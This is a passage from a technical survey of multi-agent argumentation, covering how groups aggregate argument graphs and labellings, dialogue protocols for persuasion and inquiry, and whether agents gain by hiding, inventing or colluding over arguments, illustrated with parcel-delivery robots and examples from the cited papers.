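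Nomination also lets one agent impose any attack it likes. Coste-Marquis and colleagues had already objected to taking the union of everyone's attacks, because one agent could then overrule 999 others. In an open environment, this seems a serious drawback, even though nomination preserves admissibility.

Giving an agent a veto prevents cycles because the combined framework can contain only attacks from that agent's own graph, which is acyclic. If agent 1 had a veto over the scouts' reports, the group would drop c→a and accept *a* and *c*. If all three agents had vetoes, no attacks would remain and the group would accept every report.

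The condition on the number of arguments matters. With twenty agents and only three arguments, a group could require 14 votes for each attack and avoid cycles without giving anyone a veto. A cycle of three attacks would need 42 votes, but if every agent's graph is acyclic, each agent can recognise at most two of the three attacks, which gives at most 40 votes. A cycle of two attacks would need 28 votes and could get at most 20.

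Another option is to give up independence. Distance-based merging restricted to acyclic frameworks does this, because whether it keeps one attack depends on the others. Chen and Endriss note that distance-based rules can guarantee chosen properties of the result but are computationally intractable. In *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks*, Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic (2015) tested existing methods against the properties researchers had proposed. They concluded that no method seemed fully satisfactory and that some properties were too demanding.

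### One graph, several verdicts

The trouble can arise even when agents agree on the attacks. In *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, Caminada and Pigozzi imagine three European leaders deciding whether to nationalise the failing Hortis Bank. They agree to do so if and only if its survival is critical for Europe's financial sector and nationalising it would be legal.

We can represent this with five arguments. Uncritical ("its survival isn't critical") and Illegal ("nationalising it would be illegal") both attack Bailout. Uncritical and its opposite, Critical, attack each other, as do Illegal and its opposite, Legal. The leaders label the arguments as follows:

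| | Uncritical | Illegal | Bailout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yves | in | out | out |
| Jan Peter | out | in | out |
| Jean-Claude | out | out | in |
| Majority | out | out | out |

Each leader's labelling is complete, but the majority's isn't, because it rejects Bailout without accepting either of its attackers. A spokesman explaining the decision could only give a reason that the group had rejected. This is the discursive dilemma from the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups can combine opinions on logically connected questions. The three robots that voted on wind, cloud and rain had the same problem.

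The leaders could vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow. Bailout would then be in, although only Jean-Claude supports it. They could also vote only on the decision, but they would have no agreed reason for it. In a sharper conflict described by Caminada and Pigozzi, a court can award damages only if it finds a duty of care, negligence and causation. Each of three judges denies a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose damages. But a majority affirms each condition, so voting on the reasons would award them.

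Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé studied the rule that gives each argument its most popular label, known as argument-wise plurality. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, showed that it treats agents, arguments and labels alike and respects unanimous votes, but can fail to produce a complete labelling. They then asked whether any other rule could do better, and proved several impossibility theorems. One of them concerns groups with an even number of agents. There are graphs for which no rule can do all of the following:

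- accept every combination of complete labellings as input;
- treat all agents alike;
- use only the votes on an argument to label it, in the same way for every argument;
- adopt any labelling that everyone submits;
- always return a complete labelling.

The parcel example shows why. North and South attack each other, and both attack Replace. Suppose half the agents accept North and the other half accept South, so all of them reject Replace. North and South then have the same number of votes for each label, so the rule must label them the same way. They can't both be in, because they attack each other, or both be out, because neither would have an accepted attacker. Both must therefore be undecided, which requires Replace to be undecided too. But the rule must also label Replace out, as it would if every agent had submitted the same labelling with Replace out. The votes on Replace are the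 same in both cases, and only those votes can affect its label.

Awad and colleagues prove a related result for groups whose size is divisible by three, where all three labels can tie. The result assumes that the rule treats "in", "out" and "undecided" interchangeably, which is harder to justify if "undecided" is halfway between "in" and "out". They also identify restrictions on the graph under which plurality voting always works.

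Allowing abstentions doesn't remove the general difficulty. Caminada and Pigozzi cite a theorem from judgment aggregation that a rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts all consistent inputs, always gives a complete and consistent result, decides each question independently and respects unanimity. If people may abstain, similar assumptions lead to an oligarchy, in which the group adopts a position exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup does. Both results apply only when the questions are sufficiently connected. Independence again looks like the condition to question, because the attacks in an argumentation framework show how arguments depend on each other.

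### Cautious operators

Caminada and Pigozzi require the group's evaluation to be compatible with each member's, as well as consistent. Compatibility means that the group never accepts an argument that a member rejects or rejects one that a member accepts. Without it, if Jan Peter decided that the bank's survival wasn't critical, the majority would have a consistent case against the bailout, but Jean-Claude would have to defend a decision he thought was wrong.

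Their skeptical operator works in two stages:

1. Label an argument "in" if everyone accepts it and "out" if everyone rejects it. Label all others "undecided".
2. Look for any "in" argument whose attackers aren't all out, and any "out" argument with no accepted attacker. Change these to "undecided", and repeat until there are none left.

The credulous operator is more permissive in the first stage. It accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. If one robot accepts North and rejects South while another is undecided about both, the credulous operator accepts North, but the skeptical operator leaves it undecided. The super credulous operator adds a third stage, which accepts or rejects any undecided argument whose label now follows from those of its attackers.

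All three operators leave the bailout and both reasons against it undecided, because the leaders hold opposite views on every argument. One dissenter among a thousand agents would have the same effect, since the number of members who hold each view does not affect the result.

The operators also fail to preserve unanimity. Suppose half of a group accepts North, half accepts South, and everyone accepts Budget, the argument that robot A won't have to pay for a replacement parcel. The skeptical operator first labels Budget "in" and Replace "out", and leaves North and South "undecided". Replace has no accepted attacker, so the operator relabels it "undecided", and then does the same to Budget. This is a case of floating reinstatement, and Caminada and Pigozzi cite Horty's doubts about accepting such conclusions.

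The case for counting votes rests partly on the Condorcet jury theorem. If members judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three independent robots that are each right 70% of the time will have a correct majority 78% of the time. Caminada and Pigozzi respond with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Philip Pettit. A witness who remembers a black getaway car may reasonably give way to several equally reliable witnesses who remember a blue one. Someone who opposes the death penalty has less reason to give way, because that belief is tied to many of their other beliefs. On this view, compatibility suits moral and political decisions better than factual disputes, such as where a parcel is.

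The operators may add little in a large group with diverse opinions. If the members together hold every complete labelling of the graph, the skeptical operator returns the grounded labelling, which a single agent could have computed alone.

The repair stages can also follow a majority vote. If we apply the second stage to the leaders' majority labelling, the group still rejects Uncritical and Illegal but leaves Bailout undecided. If we then apply the third stage, Bailout becomes "in", the same result as voting on the reasons. This procedure guarantees a complete labelling but gives up both compatibility and independence.

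Groups can also combine extensions instead of labellings. Delobelle and Mailly's *A tool for merging extensions of abstract argumentation frameworks* describes a Java program that does this and can require the result to satisfy a given constraint. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) examines whether members could gain by misreporting their views.

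### Which principle do people prefer?

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) compared two principles. Under the plurality principle, the group adopts the most popular label. Under the compatibility principle, the group can't accept anything a member rejects or reject anything a member accepts. They recruited 400 US residents online and gave each six short stories about a ten-member committee.

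In one story, a government committee considers whether to stock up on flu medicine because a virologist has warned of a pandemic. Journalists say the virologist has a financial interest in the companies that make the medicine, but the virologist's employer denies it. Participants saw how the committee had voted on the objection and on the reply. They then chose whether the committee should decide to stock up, as plurality implies, or declare itself undecided and postpone the decision.

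The researchers varied three things:

- **The size of the majority.** Half the experimental groups saw votes of 9 to 1, and half saw votes of 6 to 4.
- **The framing.** Some participants read only the basic story. Others also read a reminder of the consequences, a statement that every member would have to defend the decision, or a statement that every member would share responsibility for a mistake.
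- **Personal harm.** Three of each participant's six stories involved harm to an individual, such as banning a footballer for three games.

Overall, 64% of the answers followed plurality. Participants chose it significantly more often than chance in 11 of the 16 conditions and never significantly preferred compatibility. Support for plurality was 59% when the decision would harm someone and 68% when it wouldn't. It was also lower for narrow majorities. The paper reports 58% for votes of 6 to 4 and 64% for votes of 9 to 1, but the 64% seems to be a misprint. It should be about 70% to fit the overall average, and the paper's analysis of variance also implies a gap of about 12 percentage points.

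The framing made no significant difference (p = .11). This counts against the main argument for compatibility, that members will find the group's decision easier to defend. Awad and colleagues suggest that participants may have weighed the discomfort of a few members defending a decision they opposed against that of everyone defending an indecision nobody voted for. After a 6 to 4 vote, following the majority causes less total discomfort if defending indecision is more than 40% as unpleasant as defending a decision one opposed.

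Participants weren't on the committees, so they may have underestimated how unpleasant it is to defend a decision after voting against it. The stories also never included a discursive dilemma, because the majority's views on the objection and the reply were always consistent with each other. The results show how people weigh a minority's opinion against a majority's, but not what the three leaders should do when the majority's views contradict each other.

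### Votes in online discussions

The organisers of an online discussion may want to know which positions the participants hold, rather than reach a single verdict. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) represent a discussion as an argumentation framework and record which arguments each voter approves of. Each preferred extension is a consistent point of view. Their voting rules select several extensions that together represent the voters, using ideas from elections in which people approve of candidates for a committee. They compare the rules theoretically and in simulations, and recommend different ones for different situations.

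To see why representation matters, suppose 100 people discuss whether to close a street to cars. Sixty approve of the arguments for closing it permanently, and 55 of those 60 also approve of the arguments for closing it at weekends. The other 40 approve only of the arguments for keeping it open. If the organisers report the two most popular positions, both will be kinds of closure, and 40 people will be left out. A rule designed to represent as many people as possible will instead select permanent closure and keeping the street open.

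Selecting extensions avoids the three leaders' problem, because every reported position can defend itself against the attacks in the graph. But someone must first build the graph, and participants may dispute the attacks in it, just as the agents did with the scouts' reports.

Organisers could also use votes as base strengths in a gradual semantics. An argument with 80 votes for it and 20 against might start at 0.8, and under DF-QuAD a single objection of strength 0.5 would reduce it to 0.4. This produces a ranking even when opinions are evenly divided. But it risks the double counting that Oren and Yun found with ratings, since some of the 20 may have voted against the argument because of that objection.

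## What rules can govern a dispute between agents?

Aggregation rules take each agent's view as fixed, but agents can also exchange reasons, which may change their views. To do this, programs need a protocol that specifies which moves each participant may make at each point. Prakken describes a dialogue system as having a topic language for the subject of the dispute, such as where a parcel is, and a communication language for moves, such as claiming or challenging. Other rules determine the outcome and how each move changes the participants' commitments.

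### Types of dialogue

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify dialogues by the situation they arise from, the goal that the participants share, and each participant's own aims. Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, list the five main types, which are illustrated here with the parcel robots:

| Type | What the participants try to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | share knowledge | A asks D whether it has seen the parcel |
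| Inquiry | discover something new together | A and D combine clues to work out where the parcel is |
| Persuasion | resolve a conflict of opinion | D and E each defend their own sighting |
| Negotiation | find a way to cooperate despite conflicting interests | D and E both want the only charging point |
| Deliberation | agree on a plan of action | the robots decide who will collect the parcel |

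The same moves can serve different types of dialogue. In persuasion, a participant may reasonably leave out facts that help the other side, but in an inquiry this could spoil the result.

### A persuasion dialogue

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, presents a family of protocols for two participants, a proponent who defends a claim and an opponent who challenges it. Every move after the first must reply to an earlier move by the other participant, though not necessarily the latest one. A reply either attacks that move or surrenders to it:

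| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim something | ask why | concede the claim |
| Ask why | give an argument | retract the claim |
| Give an argument | ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument that defeats it | concede a premise or the conclusion |

Claiming or conceding a statement commits the speaker to it, and retracting it removes the commitment. Giving an argument commits the speaker to its premises and conclusion, while asking "why?" creates no commitment. Commitments are public positions and may differ from beliefs. For example, a suspect who pleads innocent is committed to the claim that he is innocent, even if he knows he is guilty.

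An influential earlier system, published by Mackenzie in 1979, also has a "question" move, which lets one participant ask the other to take a position on a statement. But the system doesn't require moves to be connected, so one participant can claim p, the other can claim q, and the first can then ask about r.

In Prakken's main example, Paul and Olga argue about whether Paul's car is safe. The table applies his rules to each move:

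| Move | Replies to | Paul's commitments | Olga's commitments | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that the car is safe | – | safe | none | Paul |
| 2. Olga asks why | 1 | safe | none | Olga |
| 3. Paul argues that it is safe because it has an airbag | 2 | safe, airbag | none | Paul |
| 4. Olga concedes the airbag | 3 | safe, airbag | airbag | Paul |
| 5. Olga argues that it is not safe, because newspapers report airbags expanding without cause | 3 | safe, airbag | airbag, reports, not safe | Olga |
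| 6. Paul concedes that the reports exist | 5 | safe, airbag, reports | airbag, reports, not safe | Olga |
| 7. Paul argues that the reports prove nothing, because newspapers are unreliable on technology | 5 | safe, airbag, reports, newspapers unreliable, reports prove nothing | airbag, reports, not safe | Paul |
| 8. Olga argues that it is not safe, because its top speed is high | 3 | as after move 7 | airbag, reports, not safe, high speed | Olga |

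The last column comes from the tree of replies. An attacking move, or the opening claim, is "in" if the other participant has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is "out". The proponent is winning when move 1 is in. After move 8, nothing attacks Olga's argument about speed, so it is in and Paul's argument about the airbag is out. Olga's "why" is therefore in, and Paul's claim is out. A participant can concede one premise without surrendering to the whole argument, so Olga could accept the premise about the airbag in move 4 and still attack the argument in move 5.

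Philosophers usually have such a dialogue end when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. But a stubborn participant can prevent both by challenging the premises of every new argument. Prakken's rules determine who is winning at every stage, so the participants can agree to stop.

In Prakken's stricter protocol, the turn passes as soon as the speaker is winning, and each attack has to change who is winning. Paul and Olga's dialogue follows these rules. The rules keep a dispute focused, but they concern only its structure, so "You owe me 50,000 dollars because the earth is round" could count as relevant. Requiring every move to reply to an earlier one also excludes some useful tactics. Prakken imagines a witness who says that a suspect was at home with them. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether the day was in the summer holiday, then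 points out that students are away then. The two questions don't attack anything the witness has said, so the protocol doesn't allow them.

Prakken proved that the tree of replies agrees with grounded semantics if the dialogue is finite, contains no concessions or retractions, and the participants have made every counterargument that their statements allow. Under these conditions, the proponent is winning exactly when the premises that the participants have successfully defended justify an argument for the main claim. The theorem doesn't cover Paul and Olga's dialogue, because both made concessions. It also doesn't cover systems that judge an argument by its weakest link, because in such systems supporting a premise with a further argument can weaken the whole argument.

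The theorem is about what the participants have said, not what they know. If Paul knows that his car has a speed limiter but forgets to mention it, he still loses.

### Building arguments together

Black and Hunter's inquiry dialogues provide a guarantee about private knowledge. Black and Hunter designed them with medicine in mind, where different people often hold different parts of the evidence. The two agents in a dialogue use a version of Defeasible Logic Programming in which every fact and rule is defeasible. Each belief has a preference level, with 1 the most preferred, and an argument takes the level of its least preferred belief.

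The agents can open a dialogue, assert an argument or close. Asserting an argument adds its facts and rules to the speaker's commitments, and the other agent can then use them too. A dialogue ends when both agents close in succession. There are two kinds:

- In a **warrant inquiry**, the agents test whether an argument for a claim survives all the counterarguments they can build between them.
- In an **argument inquiry**, one agent names a rule and both try to supply its premises. Agents can open one inside another dialogue.

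In their medical example, a patient's agent knows that she has breast pain, that the pain is non-cyclical and that she is pregnant. A surgeon's agent has two rules, which are only illustrations and not medical guidance. Non-cyclical breast pain is a reason for a mammogram (level 3), and pregnancy is a reason against one (level 1). Neither agent can build an argument about the mammogram alone, so they proceed as follows:

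1. The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry about the mammogram. The patient's agent has nothing to contribute yet and offers to close.
2. The surgeon's agent opens an argument inquiry about its first rule. The patient's agent asserts the two facts about pain, and the surgeon's agent uses them to assert an argument for the mammogram.
3. The surgeon's agent opens an argument inquiry about its second rule. The patient's agent asserts the pregnancy, and the surgeon's agent asserts an argument against the mammogram.
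4. Neither agent has anything to add, so both close.

The argument for the mammogram has level 3. The argument against it has level 2, the level of the belief that the patient is pregnant, so it defeats the argument for the mammogram. The inquiry ends without a warrant for the mammogram.

Both agents follow what Black and Hunter call the exhaustive strategy. An agent asserts a permitted argument if it can build one. Otherwise it opens an argument inquiry about one of its rules if the protocol allows, and it closes only when it can do neither. They proved that the agents always reach the same verdict on an argument as a single agent with all their beliefs would. The proof has three parts:

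- **Soundness:** the agents assert only what they can build from their own beliefs and each other's commitments, so nothing enters the dialogue from outside the pooled beliefs.
- **Completeness:** the dialogue can't end while either agent still has a relevant argument to assert or rule to explore.
- **Termination:** each agent has finitely many beliefs and can't repeat a move, so the agents eventually run out of moves.

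This requires two honest agents that both follow the strategy and whose beliefs don't change during the dialogue. The verdict also covers only the first argument an agent asserts for the claim. Suppose the first argument for a mammogram depends on the pain being non-cyclical, and the patient's diary refutes this. A second argument, based on a lump, might survive every objection, but the verdict would still be no warrant.

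Matching the pooled beliefs isn't always desirable either. Black and Hunter point out that when a medical student and a consultant discuss a diagnosis, the best outcome might be the one the consultant would reach without the student's beliefs.

Later systems offer similar guarantees. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* (2015) also compares the outcome with the agents' combined beliefs. Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, let agents leave out parts of an argument and correct each other when they fill the gaps differently.

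### More than two participants

Black and Hunter expect that adding more agents to their inquiries would be straightforward. The agents could speak in a fixed order and send every move to everyone. Competition makes this harder, because an agent may face several opponents with different arguments and has to choose which to answer.

In *Extended Defeasible Reasoning for Common Goals in n-Person Argumentation Games*, Pham, Governatori and Thakur (2009) use defeasible logic to govern a dispute as a game. Each agent has private rules, and the group shares background rules that take priority over them. Each agent begins by broadcasting an argument for its own goal. In later rounds, it can defend its claim, attack another claim or pass, and the game ends when every agent passes. An agent that can't defend its proposal against the majority has to go along with them.

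An agent chooses which premise to attack by counting how many opposing arguments use each one. This count is the premise's weight. Suppose two robots argue that a bridge is safe, and a third argues that it is unsafe. The first two rely on the same inspection report, one to infer the condition of the steel and the other to infer the condition of the foundations. The report has a weight of 2, while the premises about the steel and the foundations have a weight of 1 each. The third robot should attack the report, because refuting it would make both opponents reconsider.

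The weights indicate which premise is most useful to refute, not which is most likely to be false. A premise that many agents share may also be the hardest to refute. Because unsuccessful agents must follow the majority, copies of one agent can rig the outcome, just as they can in a vote.

A claim can also fail when no single opponent contradicts it. Suppose the group has a rule that paid orders ship today, and an overriding rule that parcels containing batteries don't ship today if they are going by air. Robot A knows that an order is paid and contains batteries, and it argues for shipping today. In an argument about something else, another robot mentions that the parcel is going by air. Combined with what A knows about the batteries, this defeats A's claim.

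To detect such cases, an agent combines everyone's arguments with its own knowledge, using ambiguity propagation because it has no ranking of the other agents. In an example with the same structure, Pham and colleagues advise the agent to dispute the other agent's premise (here, that the parcel is going by air) and withhold its own damaging fact (here, the batteries). That may help A win, but the group could then ship a parcel that its own rules forbid. Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy would have A disclose the batteries if they were relevant, so the two approaches suit groups with different aims.

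### Length and privacy

An inquiry reaches the same verdict as pooling all the agents' beliefs. Black and Hunter argue against pooling because some beliefs are private and sending very large knowledge bases may take too many resources. Their dialogues direct the search so that agents share only beliefs that could be relevant.

The medical example shows no such saving. The patient's agent disclosed all three of its facts and the surgeon's agent disclosed both its rules. This took 17 moves, nine of which were attempts to close the dialogue, while pooling would have taken one message from the patient's agent. The dialogue would be more useful if the patient's record contained thousands of entries irrelevant to the mammogram, since those would stay private. But it doesn't protect a sensitive fact that is relevant, such as the pregnancy. If an agent withholds such a fact, it is no longer following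 the strategy, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Black developed another strategy that still guarantees the result reflects everything the participants know, but often removes redundant parts of the tree of arguments. In Prakken's persuasion dialogues, participants choose what to reveal, which gives them more privacy, but the result may not reflect everything they know.

### Does arguing improve the outcome?

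Most tests that compare argued dialogue with simpler exchanges concern deliberation, where agents need to agree on an action but not on the reasons for it. In a system by Elizabeth Black and Katie Atkinson (*Seventh International Workshop on Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2010), two agents exchange value-based arguments about how to achieve a shared goal, and each applies its own ranking of values. They can agree without pooling their knowledge or settling on a common ranking. Two colleagues, for example, can choose the same restaurant, one because it is cheap and the other because it is close.

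Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, simulated two-party deliberation with different numbers of values, actions and arguments, and compared it with a simple procedure for reaching consensus without exchanging arguments. They measured quality by whether each agent would still find the chosen action agreeable if it knew everything both agents knew. This is a better test than counting agreements, because agents can agree on a bad plan when neither mentions its flaw.

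In *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues noted that researchers often assume arguing helps. They tested this with agents that used ASPIC, and found that a strategy that used arguments was more effective than one that didn't. *On the benefits of argumentation schemes in deliberative dialogues* (2012) suggests a reason: agents that used suitable patterns of argument shared more relevant information about conflicts between their plans, goals and norms, and resolved those conflicts more effectively.

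These results support giving reasons over exchanging bare proposals, at least in simulations, but they depend on the scenarios researchers generate. Arguments can't improve a decision if neither agent knows anything that would change the other's mind, and they help most when each has a crucial fact that the other lacks. Kok, Meyer and colleagues report in *A Methodology for the Generation of Multi-Agent Argumentation Dialogue Scenarios* that there is very little research on how to generate such scenarios in a meaningful way.

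Dialogue can at best do as well as pooling all the agents' knowledge, if its outcome is judged against that combined knowledge. The case for dialogue therefore depends on how much communication and disclosure it avoids, which will vary with how much of each agent's knowledge is relevant.

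## Can an agent gain by hiding or inventing arguments?

Black and Hunter's inquiry dialogues match the agents' pooled knowledge only if both agents disclose everything relevant. An agent with a stake in the verdict may do better by keeping quiet. Suppose a courier robot earns a fee for each trip and wants the group to accept Collect from the parcel example. Another robot has disclosed Log (C's camera is broken), which defeats Blocked (C saw a fallen tree), the only argument that attacks Collect. Only the courier knows that a technician repaired the camera before C made its report. This gives it a new argument, Repair, which attacks Log. Grounded semantics gives these labels:

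| | Repair | Log | Blocked | Collect | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier discloses Repair | in | out | in | out | {Repair, Blocked} |
| The courier hides Repair | absent | in | out | in | {Log, Collect} |

The courier gets its trip by hiding a true argument, and the group sends it towards a fallen tree. The others can't easily catch the courier because they don't know it had heard about the repair. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) describes this sort of lie as almost impossible to detect in practice.

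### When honesty pays

Rahwan and Larson asked when agents would have no reason to hide anything. They used mechanism design, a branch of economics about designing rules that lead self-interested people to produce a good result for the group. In their mechanism, all the agents report their arguments at the same time, and a program pools the reports and accepts the grounded extension. The mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting all its arguments always serves an agent at least as well as any other report, whatever the other agents report.

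Whether an agent can gain by hiding or inventing arguments depends on what it wants. Rahwan and Larson assumed that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever an argument fails. They proved that, under this assumption, the mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent has an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. An indirect defeat is a path with an odd number of attacks, such as the three attacks from Repair to Collect.

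They also present this condition as necessary, but the courier's case seems to be a counterexample. The courier has one accepted argument whether it discloses Repair or hides it, so if it only counted acceptances, it would gain nothing by hiding Repair. If it had a second argument that also depended on the road being open, hiding Repair would raise its total from one to two.

Most agents in a dispute care about a particular claim, not a total. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, therefore give each agent one focal argument that it wants accepted. The exact condition for honesty is that hiding arguments never turns a loss into a win, which is hard to check. They also prove two conditions that are easier to read off a graph:

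- If agents can hide arguments but not invent them, honesty is best when none of an agent's arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument.
- If agents can also invent arguments, honesty is best when, in addition, no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends its focal argument.

The courier's graph meets neither condition, because Repair indirectly defeats Collect, and Log, which belongs to another robot, defends Collect. Even when the conditions fail, an agent can still do as well by being honest. If the courier also had a new photograph of the clear road that attacked Blocked, Collect would be accepted with or without Repair.

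Neither paper estimates how often the conditions hold, but a rough calculation suggests they may rarely hold. Suppose each agent has ten arguments besides its focal argument, and each of these has an independent 90% chance of not defeating the focal argument, even indirectly. One agent then meets the first condition with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and five agents all meet it with probability of about 0.5%. The condition on invented arguments is even stricter, because it fails if anyone else could make a reply that helps the agent. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same question for preferred semantics in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

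### Choosing which rules to disclose

When agents take turns, they can wait to see what the other side discloses. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, discuss a murder suspect whose ID card turned up near the scene. He says someone had stolen it. Later, he gives the alibi that he was at facility A. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor couldn't have made that argument until the suspect supplied its premise.

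In their game, a proponent and an opponent share some facts and rules, and each also has private rules. On each turn, a player discloses some of its private rules, which both players can use from then on. The proponent's disclosure must make the disputed claim provable, and the opponent's must stop it from being provable. In a stricter version, the opponent must prove the opposite claim. A player who can't make a successful move loses.

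Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, use a small set of rules to show how disclosing too much can lose the game. We can make it concrete with a dispute about a road. Both players know that a bus ran this morning, that there are tyre tracks, and that no repair crew is at work. Their private rules are as follows:

- **Proponent:** bus ran ⇒ road open; tyre tracks ⇒ lorry passed; lorry passed ⇒ road open
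- **Opponent:** lorry passed ⇒ bridge damaged; bridge damaged, no repair crew ⇒ ¬road open

If the proponent discloses only its rule about the bus, the opponent can't show that a lorry passed, so it has no reply. If the proponent discloses all three rules, the opponent can use the lorry to argue that the bridge is damaged. Neither side's rules outrank the other's, so "road open" is no longer provable.

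The same paper gives a second set of rules in which disclosing everything wins, because one of the proponent's spare rules disables the opponent's counterargument. This is an advantage only when there is a single exchange, since in a longer game the proponent could keep the spare rule until it needed it. For games with abstract arguments, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri report a proof that a player never gains by playing more than a minimal successful set.

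Finding a successful set of rules is NP-complete, although working out what follows from a given set takes only linear time. The problem is in NP because a program can quickly check any proposed set. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri translate a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into the game. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing which variables are true. The translation has three parts:

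1. For each variable x, the player has the private rules ⇒ x and ⇒ ¬x.
2. For each clause, shared rules derive the clause from any one of its alternatives.
3. A final shared rule derives the disputed claim from all the clauses together.

If the player discloses both rules for x, they block each other, and neither x nor ¬x is provable. To succeed, the player must therefore choose consistent values that satisfy every clause, which solves the 3SAT problem. With 20 variables, the player has 40 private rules and can disclose any of about 1.1 trillion sets of them.

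Choosing a move is also NP-complete under grounded semantics, but it can be harder under others. If the player wants an argument to belong to every preferred extension, the problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. The corresponding question about incomplete frameworks has the same complexity, because choosing which private arguments to add to a graph is the same task as choosing a completion.

### Guessing what the other side knows

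The courier can decide what to hide without knowing anything about the other robots, because Repair can never help Collect. Other arguments may help or harm, depending on what the opponent knows. Suppose the proponent in the road dispute gets only one turn. Its rule about the bus fails if the opponent knows that the bus took a detour, and adding the rules about the lorry fails if the opponent knows about the bridge. The proponent should therefore rely on the bus alone if it thinks the opponent is less likely to know about the detour than about the bridge.

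Such a guess is a simple opponent model. Matthias Thimm and others have studied how agents can use these models to choose arguments. The models can improve an agent's choices, but Governatori, Maher and Olivieri point out that they don't make the worst cases easier. Even if an agent knows all its opponent's arguments, finding a strategy that wins against every reply is a PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

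Opponent models can also help an agent deceive. *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (Kokusho and Takahashi) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to apply to the same laboratory as her. She knows that its professor isn't generous, but she believes that Bob doesn't know this and that he wants a generous professor, so she tells him that the professor is generous. Bob knows the truth and accuses her of hiding it.

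Kokusho and Takahashi simulated such dialogues with graphs of fewer than 20 arguments. Each agent had its own graph and a prediction of the other's, and one agent knew roughly twice as many arguments as the other. The persuader won more often when it could use arguments it didn't accept. It did worse when it had a better prediction of its opponent's graph, but the opponents' graphs were also different in those cases, so the result is weak evidence about whether opponent models help.

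One protocol lets an agent accuse another of hiding a counterargument. The accused must immediately rebut the accusation or it loses. This deters some deception, but an honest agent with no rebuttal ready also loses, so a dishonest agent could win by making false accusations.

### Bribes and audits

Agents often argue on someone else's behalf, and a representative may take a bribe. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri describe a game that two corrupt players can fix, and a dispute over a courier's fee has the same structure. Each argument below attacks the one before it:

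1. **Fee** (courier's side): The courier delivered the parcel, so the customer owes the fee.
2. **Late** (customer's side): The parcel was late, so the customer owes nothing.
3. **Storm** (courier's side): A storm closed the road, so the delay doesn't count.
4. **Records** (customer's side): The weather station recorded no storm.
5. **Fault** (customer's side): The weather station wasn't working that day.

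Normally the players would use the first four arguments in order, and the customer would win. But if the customer's representative has taken a bribe, it can play Late and Fault together. The courier's side then replies with Storm. Records is useless because Fault has already defeated it, so the courier wins. The courier would also have won if everyone had disclosed everything. Preventing collusion therefore protects the client, but doesn't necessarily make the verdict better informed.

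*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) suggests that computational difficulty could discourage corruption, an idea that began in research on election rigging. Colluding players have to find a sequence of moves that looks normal and ends with their chosen winner. Under grounded semantics, this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while finding an honest move is only NP-complete. Exploiting stolen knowledge of the other side's arguments is harder still, because it requires finding a strategy that always wins, which is PSPACE-complete. The protection against collusion can disappear under stable semantics. If the proponent wants its argument in every stable extension, or in at least one, colluding is no harder than the problem one of the players faces in finding an honest move.

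Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, found corrupt behaviour that the earlier model missed and strengthened the model to detect it. One added standard forbids unnecessary arguments in a move. An auditor could then use the public record to object to Fault, since Late was enough on its own. With this standard, all the aims in the 2016 paper become resistant to corruption.

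However, no set of fair standards can expose all collusion. Suppose a representative can answer an objection in two ways, and each answer defeats a different argument that the representative may need later. An honest representative has to guess which argument to keep, so a bribed one can find out from the other side which argument it will need, give that one up, and claim it guessed wrong.

The main weakness of this protection is that it depends on how hard the problems are in the worst case. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri acknowledge this and call for tests of how hard they are in practice. Two people could plan the fraud over the courier's fee by hand, and a player with ten private arguments has only 1,024 sets to try. Crude collusion needs no calculation. The customer's representative could leave out the weather records, and only someone who knew it had them would notice.

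### False arguments, floods and delays

Under grounded semantics, an invented argument succeeds unless someone can answer it. If another robot had disclosed the repair, the courier could claim that the technician's note was a forgery. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) models debates in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win, and considers how the other player can detect them. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) turns the model into logic programs. Each player revises its own argumentation framework when it hears new arguments, so a successful falsehood can also affect what the other player argues next.

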